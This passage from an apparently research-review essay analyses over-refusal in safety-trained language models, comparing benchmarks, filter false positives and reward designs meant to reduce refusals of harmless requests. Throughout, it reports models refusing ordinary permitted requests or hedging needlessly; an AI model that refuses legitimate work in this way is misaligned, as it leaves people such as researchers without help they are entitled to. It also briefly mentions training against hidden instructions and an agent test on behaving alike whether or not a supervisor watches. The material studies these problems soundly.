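| Qwen2.5, fine-tuning | matched | 15.0% | 0% | 51.6% | 4.9% |

The matched examples greatly reduced refusals in every comparison, but the models still refused more than half of the lookalikes. Xue and colleagues write that their method brings refusals below the starting level, but none of their fine-tuning results for Llama 3 or Qwen2.5 show this. The models also answered more harmful requests than they did after training with Alpaca. When Xue and colleagues used less similar versions of the triggers as the harmless examples, the fine-tuned Llama 3 model refused 54.6% to 60.3% of ordinary requests instead of 21.1%, but answered only about 4% of harmful ones.

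The comparison with Alpaca may make the remedy look better than it is. A model that refuses 96% of school maths problems was unusually damaged by its training, and a more careful mixture of ordinary examples might have avoided much of that damage. The researchers also identified refusals by searching for stock phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot". This method would miss hedged answers and could count a safe reply to a harmful request as a failure.

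The evidence that refusal spreads is stronger. The fine-tuning used no grader, so mistaken flags can't explain the results, and over-refusal alone is poor evidence that a grader made mistakes. After reinforcement learning with Alpaca, the Llama 3 model refused nearly all harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, but it refused ordinary requests hardly more often than before, so refusal spread much less widely than after fine-tuning. If a grader wrongly flags a few answers about computer processes, the model may also start refusing similar questions whose answers the grader would have passed.

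Matched examples don't always remove a model's dependence on surface wording. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) examines training meant to protect models from hidden instructions in the text they read. With one method, models refused about 70% of harmless samples containing words such as "ignore" or "override", including instructions for ignoring whitespace when comparing files. With another method, which included harmless security documents in training, models refused only 3% to 7% of general text containing these words, but still refused 45% to 65% of text about security.

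### Refusals and blocked answers

A user may get no answer because the model refused or because a separate filter blocked the request or the answer. Some filters check the user's request before the model answers, while others check the answer as the model writes it. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes a filter that does both and lets the surrounding system interrupt the conversation.

When a filter blocks a harmless answer, the block is a false positive, like a drunk-driving fine for a sober driver. A model's refusal of a harmless request is more like the driver's decision to stay home. Earlier false positives in training can cause this refusal, but the model can also extend correct refusals of harmful requests to harmless ones.

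Wrongly blocked tasks can account for most of the usefulness lost when a filter is added. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) tests filters on models that plan physical tasks. Without a filter, one model completed 61.9% of safe tasks. A filter that checked its written plans wrongly flagged 26.8% of them, and completion fell to 45.2%. When the filter could also see an image of the surroundings, it wrongly flagged 18.1%, and completion rose to 50.7%.

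A filter's false positives and a model's learned refusals need different remedies. A developer can fix the false positives immediately by raising the filter's evidence threshold or removing the filter, at the risk of letting more harmful answers through. This doesn't change the refusals the model has already learned, which the developer can address by lowering λ in the next round of training. A test of the finished product can't show whether the filter or the model needs fixing if it counts every missing answer as a refusal.

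## Measured over-refusal and the training methods that reduce it

Researchers measure over-refusal by giving a model harmless requests that resemble harmful ones and counting how often it declines. The result depends on which requests they choose and what they count as declining.

### How the tests work

XSTest, published in 2023, includes 250 safe prompts that contain alarming words, such as a question about killing a computer process. OR-Bench, published in 2024, uses language models to write its prompts. According to *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (Kim, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025), the models write harmful prompts and turn them into harmless ones that still look toxic. A filter then keeps the prompts that models are likely to refuse, so refusal rates on OR-Bench are high by design.

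XSTest has become easy for many models. *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen3-8B, an open model from 2025, refused one of the test's 250 safe prompts, or 0.4%. With so few prompts, a difference of one percentage point is only two or three refusals. The test can still identify badly trained models. The same model refused 37.6% of the safe prompts after fine-tuning with a method called DirectRefusal.

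A model's over-refusal rate can vary widely between tests. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) trained a model that refused about 15% of the harmless prompts in OpenAI's test set but only 4.5% of the XSTest prompts they used.

Results from different papers are even harder to compare. Two 2026 papers tested STAR-1, a safety-training method, on a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, report that the trained model refused 30% of safe XSTest prompts, while Chen, Zhang and colleagues report 2.4%. On StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests, Sun's team found unsafe responses to about 1% of prompts, and Chen's team found them for 48%. The two teams probably tested differently trained versions, so only comparisons within one paper are reliable.

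Counting refusals also misses hedged answers. During training, Kim and Kumar use a judge that grades refusals from 1 to 5. A response that hedges or leaves out key details gets a 2, and one that blocks even safe related requests gets a 5. Refusal rates can also include gibberish. Kim, Tajwar and colleagues attribute one Mistral model's high refusal rate to its tendency to produce gibberish as an overcautious defence.

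Combining safety and helpfulness into one score can hide over-refusal. Sun and colleagues use the harmonic mean, which gives 0 to a model that blocks every attack and refuses every harmless request. Kim and Kumar use the quadratic mean, which gives the same model 0.71 out of 1.

These tests also exaggerate how often most people encounter over-refusal, because few ordinary requests look harmful. If 1% of harmless requests look harmful and a model refuses 22% of them, those refusals add about 0.2 percentage points to its overall refusal rate. But they mostly affect people who work with sensitive subjects, such as toxicologists and security researchers. By Kaplow's reasoning, concentrating errors on a small group generally discourages more useful activity than spreading them widely.

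### Rewarding good answers to lookalikes

Png's subsidy has to go to offenders as well as the innocent, but a developer can reserve the reward for good answers to requests it knows are harmless.

Kim, Tajwar and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on harmful prompts alone, without a reward for helpfulness. It soon earned nearly the maximum safety reward, but its responses became very short and it refused even harmless requests. A refusal, a blank response and an irrelevant remark can all earn full marks for safety. Since a good answer earned nothing extra, any risk of being flagged as unsafe made refusing the better choice.

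They then mixed in ordinary requests and lookalikes from OR-Bench, and scored the answers to these only on how well they completed the task, so the safety grader couldn't penalise a harmless answer by mistake. The lookalikes reduced refusals without making the model less safe when at least half of the 2,000 training prompts were harmful. With a larger share of harmful prompts, the model became safer but also refused more often.

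Sun and colleagues report refusal rates for a similar change. They trained DeepSeek models with GPT-4o as the grader and took the harmless requests from FalseReject, another collection of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. On these requests, the model was rewarded for recognising that the request was harmless, acting on that judgement and giving a useful answer. The table shows refusals on three tests of harmless requests and the average rate of unsafe responses on two tests of harmful ones.

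| Training | XSTest refused | OKTest refused | FalseReject refused | Average refused | Unsafe responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 3% | 3% | 8% | 4.7% | 48.3% |
| Safety training, no reward for harmless requests | 42% | 36% | 65% | 47.7% | 1.0% |
| Safety training with the reward | 10% | 18% | 39% | 22.3% | 4.0% |

The reward cut over-refusal by more than half, but the model still refused harmless lookalikes nearly five times as often as it had before safety training. It also gave more unsafe responses. If harmful requests were as common as harmless lookalikes, the model would give about one more unsafe response for every nine lookalikes it stopped refusing. It refused most often on FalseReject, although the training requests came from the same collection.

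Chen, Zhang and colleagues also use different rewards for harmful and harmless prompts, in a method they call Beacon. A reward model scores each response from 0 to 1 for safety (*s*), usefulness (*u*) and honesty (*o*). For a harmful prompt, the reward is *s*. For a harmless prompt, it is

min(*s*, (*s* + *u* + *o*)/3)

Suppose a refusal of a harmless request scores 1 for safety, 0 for usefulness and 1 for honesty. If safety were the only criterion, the refusal would earn as much as a perfect answer. Under this formula, it earns 0.67 and a perfect answer earns 1.

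But false positives still have an effect under this formula. If the reward model wrongly gives the perfect answer a safety score of only 0.5, the answer earns 0.5, and refusing is again the better choice. The method used by Kim, Tajwar and colleagues avoids this by ignoring safety scores on harmless prompts. The disadvantage is that the model isn't penalised for answering a harmless request in a harmful way.

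Beacon also keeps the model close to its original behaviour on harmless prompts by penalising changes to the probabilities of its responses. The next table shows how often Qwen3-8B refused safe XSTest prompts with and without each measure. All four versions include Beacon's other training on harmful prompts.

| Separate reward for harmless prompts | Kept close to original behaviour | Safe XSTest prompts refused |
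|---|---|---|
| no | no | 14.4% |
| yes | no | 6.6% |
| no | yes | 7.8% |
| yes | yes | 1.2% |

Keeping the model close to its original behaviour worked nearly as well as rewarding good answers, even though it doesn't depend on a grader. This result fits the idea that some over-refusal spreads from training on harmful prompts, as in the refusal-trigger study. False positives could still be a cause, because keeping the model close to its original behaviour would also limit changes caused by mistaken scores.

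With both measures, Beacon reduced harmful responses from the original model's 35.1% to 4.0% on HarmBench and from 38.4% to 2.0% on WildJailbreak. Refusals on XSTest rose only from 0.4% to 1.2%. This looks like a better tradeoff than Sun and colleagues achieved, but the two papers trained different models, and Chen, Zhang and colleagues tested harmless lookalikes only with XSTest. It is unclear how much the measures reduced safety, because the reported safety score for the full method includes refusals, while the score for the version without the two measures is too low to include that version's 14.4% refusal rate.

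Kim and Kumar's method of competing rewards is less like a subsidy, because its new reward applies to harmful prompts. All of their versions reward helpful answers to harmless requests. The new reward encourages the model to explore harmful ideas in its reasoning, as long as its final answer is safe. They expect that exploring how requests could be harmful will make the model better at recognising harmless ones.

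Kim and Kumar first combined the rewards for harmful reasoning and a safe answer into one score for the whole response. The answers soon became safe, but the reasoning kept growing more harmful. This spread to harmless requests, where the answers became less helpful, and they conclude that it made over-refusal worse. They then left out responses that already had a perfect safety score, but this made the reasoning less harmful instead of more. The final version scores the reasoning and the answer separately, so each part receives only its own reward.

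The final version scored 0.930 on the combined measure of resistance to attacks and compliance with harmless requests, compared with 0.892 for a version rewarded only for its answers and 0.910 for one with a combined reward. The harmless requests came from XSTest, FalseReject and Fortress, whose questions cover chemical, biological and nuclear subjects. The gain over the answer-only version doesn't show an equal reduction in over-refusal, because the measure also rises when the model resists more attacks.

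### More accurate graders

Better grading in training is the counterpart of more accurate evidence in court. Mu and colleagues tested this at OpenAI in 2024 by replacing people's overall ratings of responses with a grader that checks for specific features. A language model estimates the probability of each feature, such as whether a response contains an apology, refuses the request or criticises the user. Developers write rules for which combinations of features are good or bad for each kind of request.

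The reward for a response is

*R* = *R*<sub>helpful</sub> + Σ *w*<sub>i</sub> *φ*<sub>i</sub>

Here *R*<sub>helpful</sub> is the score from a reward model trained only on helpfulness, *φ*<sub>i</sub> is one of the grader's probabilities, and *w*<sub>i</sub> is its weight. A fitting program adjusts the weights so that better responses to a request score higher than worse ones by at least a fixed margin. For harmless requests, a helpful answer ranks above a refusal under the rules, so fitting the weights also sets the penalty for over-refusal.

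The table compares this method with two alternatives. Experienced members of the research team judged the responses for the first two columns of results. Automated graders judged the responses for the other two, which use prompts from XSTest and unsafe requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations.

| Training | Harmless requests refused | Unsafe responses | XSTest refused | Unsafe responses on WildChat |
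|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 1.9% | 6.4% | 0.5% | 30.7% |
| Human safety ratings | 15.3% | 0% | 4.5% | 0.2% |
| Rule-based grader | 3.0% | 2.7% | 0.5% | 4.0% |

The rule-based grader led to far fewer refusals of harmless requests than human ratings did, but also to more unsafe responses. A more lenient grader would have had the same effect, so this comparison alone doesn't show that greater accuracy caused the change.

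Mu and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that grading errors cause over-refusal, by changing the size of the grader. On their hand-labelled examples, graders of four sizes answered the narrow questions correctly 44%, 68%, 75% and 94% of the time. With larger graders, the trained model refused fewer harmless requests and stayed about as safe, whereas leniency alone would normally reduce safety. However, the accuracy figures combine false positives with other mistakes, and the fitting program uses the grader's probabilities, so changing the grader can also change the weights.

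A grader can also require stronger evidence before it penalises a response. Kim, Tajwar and colleagues deducted no reward from responses with a harmfulness score below 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. They added this margin so that the model could try more varied responses. Kaplow's trade-off between severity and proof would suggest also making the penalty heavier, but they didn't do this.

### Giving partial help

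Some questions are harmless from most people but could help a few do damage. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) gives the example of a question about igniting fireworks from a distance. OpenAI's o3 model fully answered one version but refused another that asked for the same information in more suspicious wording. OpenAI had trained o3 to judge the user's intent, so its response depended on the wording.

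For GPT-5, OpenAI instead rewarded responses for being as helpful as possible while keeping to its safety policy. A response can answer fully, give only general information, or decline and suggest alternatives. Its reward is

*r* = *h* × *s*

Here *h* is helpfulness and *s* is safety, both from 0 to 1. A refusal also gets partial credit for helpfulness if it includes an explanation and useful alternatives.

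With this reward, the model loses its whole helpfulness score for a severe violation but nothing more. For a fully helpful answer, this is the same as a penalty weight of 1. Suppose a full answer has a helpfulness of 1, a general answer 0.7 and a refusal with alternatives 0.3, and the grader gives flagged responses a safety score of 0 and all others 1. If the grader flags 2% of general answers and no refusals, a general answer earns about 0.69 on average. A full answer earns more only if its chance of being flagged is below about 31%.

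With the invented flag rates in the earlier table, the model would then answer the computer-process question fully and give general information about the historical poison. It would still answer disguised harmful requests in full, because the grader flags only 10% of those answers. The method therefore depends on a grader that can recognise dangerous details even when the request looks innocent. This should be easier than guessing the user's intention, because the details are in the answer.

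Yuan and colleagues isolated the effect of the new training by comparing two versions of a smaller model that differed only in their safety training. They tested both versions on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT and rated the helpfulness of safe responses from 1 to 4. The new training slightly increased helpfulness on ambiguous and harmless requests. Safety improved on ambiguous requests and stayed about the same on harmless ones. Helpfulness rose most on malicious requests, by more than one point. On these, the model now gave warnings and alternatives instead of a bare refusal.

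Most of the benefit therefore came from better responses to requests that the model should not have answered fully. Yuan and colleagues don't report how often either version refused harmless requests, so the small gain on those requests is only weak evidence of less over-refusal. In a separate test of 620 biology prompts, which included harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones, safety was equal and helpfulness was about half a point higher.

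Outside reviewers compared the two versions on 2,000 prompts without seeing OpenAI's policy. They found the new version more helpful 53% of the time and the old one more helpful 30%. They judged 90% of the new version's responses safe and 87% of the old one's. GPT-5 also did better than o3 in these comparisons, but the two models differ in many other ways.

Partial help can make over-refusal harder to see. When asked the fireworks question, GPT-5 withheld the technical figures and offered a checklist of questions to ask suppliers. A test that counted only outright refusals might record this response as a success, even though a licensed professional who needed the figures would still have to look elsewhere.

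### Penalties for wrong answers

The same trade-off occurs with factual questions, where a model can say "I don't know" instead of risking a mistake. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses *k* points and "I don't know" earns nothing. A model that is right with probability *c* does better to answer if

*c* > *k*/(1 + *k*)

This is the earlier refusal condition with a penalty weight of *k* + 1. The table shows how sure the model must be for answering to have a higher expected score than refusing, first with a perfect grader and then with one that rejects 5% of correct answers.

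| Points lost for a wrong answer | Perfect grader | Grader that rejects 5% of correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 53% |
| 3 | 75% | 79% |
| 9 | 90% | 95% |
| 19 | 95% | 100% |

The damage from a given rate of grader mistakes depends on the size of the penalty. The mistakes make little difference when the penalty is 1 point, but when it is 19 points, they leave the model with nothing to gain from answering, even when it is certain of the answer.

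Bottman and Oblomkov's experiments, which included this choice on school maths problems, support this kind of threshold.

More abstention can be an improvement, however, because a model that doesn't know an answer should say so. A penalty for guessing encourages this. Refusing a harmless request that the model could answer well makes the model less useful. A test of abstention therefore has to separate questions the model could have answered correctly from those it would have got wrong.

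### Other explanations for over-refusal

None of these safety-training studies varies the penalty weight and the grader's false positive rate separately, so the evidence that mistaken penalties cause over-refusal is indirect. It comes mainly from the experiment with larger graders.

Some experiments outside safety training do control the errors. Rad and colleagues set two error rates separately when training models to write programs, but correct programs earned 1 and incorrect ones 0, so the models could not avoid a heavier penalty by refusing. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) describes tests of a Claude Sonnet agent in five simple grid-based games, with false danger warnings at rates from 0% to 50%. In two games, the false warnings had no effect at any rate. In another, where the agent had to behave the same way whether or not a supervisor was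 present, its score fell from 41 to 17 once the rate reached 20%. The agent learned by reflecting on the warnings between episodes, so the results provide little evidence about training with penalties.

Over-refusal can also occur without any grader, as in the refusal-trigger study. DirectRefusal also trains on example responses instead of scores. In tests by Chen, Zhang and colleagues, it raised refusals of safe XSTest prompts on four models from about 1% or less to between 32% and 50%.

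Narrow training data is a more likely cause. When Mu and colleagues first trained a model on human ratings, it refused every harmless request in the test. They found that the data contained too few low-rated refusals of harmless requests, so the reward model hadn't learned that such refusals were bad. The 15.3% refusal rate in the table was measured after they corrected the data.

The form of the training examples also affects how often models refuse legitimate requests. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) separates training responses into a refusal statement, such as "I can't help with that", and the reasons for refusing. Standard refusal statements led models to rely on superficial features of a request. Training on the reasons alone reduced false refusals and rarely made the models less safe.

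Over-refusal may also come from the model's original training on general text. According to *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), models learn at that stage to represent toxic prompts and prompts that only seem toxic in similar ways. When developers later train the model to refuse toxic prompts, the refusals spread to the ones that only seem toxic. The paper proposes extra training that makes the model represent the two kinds differently, which reduced over-refusal while preserving safety.

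Developers may also intend some of the refusals that users consider excessive. OpenAI's earlier policy told models to refuse requests for instructions for wrongdoing, and requests that closely resembled them. The newer policy allows general information unless it would give meaningful help to someone planning harm. For example, a model may now describe common methods of car theft in broad terms. A grader that flagged such an answer under the old policy was applying the rule correctly. A more accurate grader would have flagged it too, so OpenAI had to change the rule to allow it.

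Several of these causes can operate at once, and they require different remedies. To separate them, researchers could train four copies of one model on the same data and under the same policy, each with a different combination of penalty weight (5 or 20) and grader error (wrongly flagging 2% or 10% of answers to one kind of harmless request). If a good answer earns 1 and a refusal 0, then under the refusal condition, only the copy with the heavier penalty and the less accurate grader should learn to refuse those requests. If narrow data or the policy is the main cause, all four copies should refuse about equally often. The training method would have to preserve the size of the penalty, which standard GRPO doesn't.
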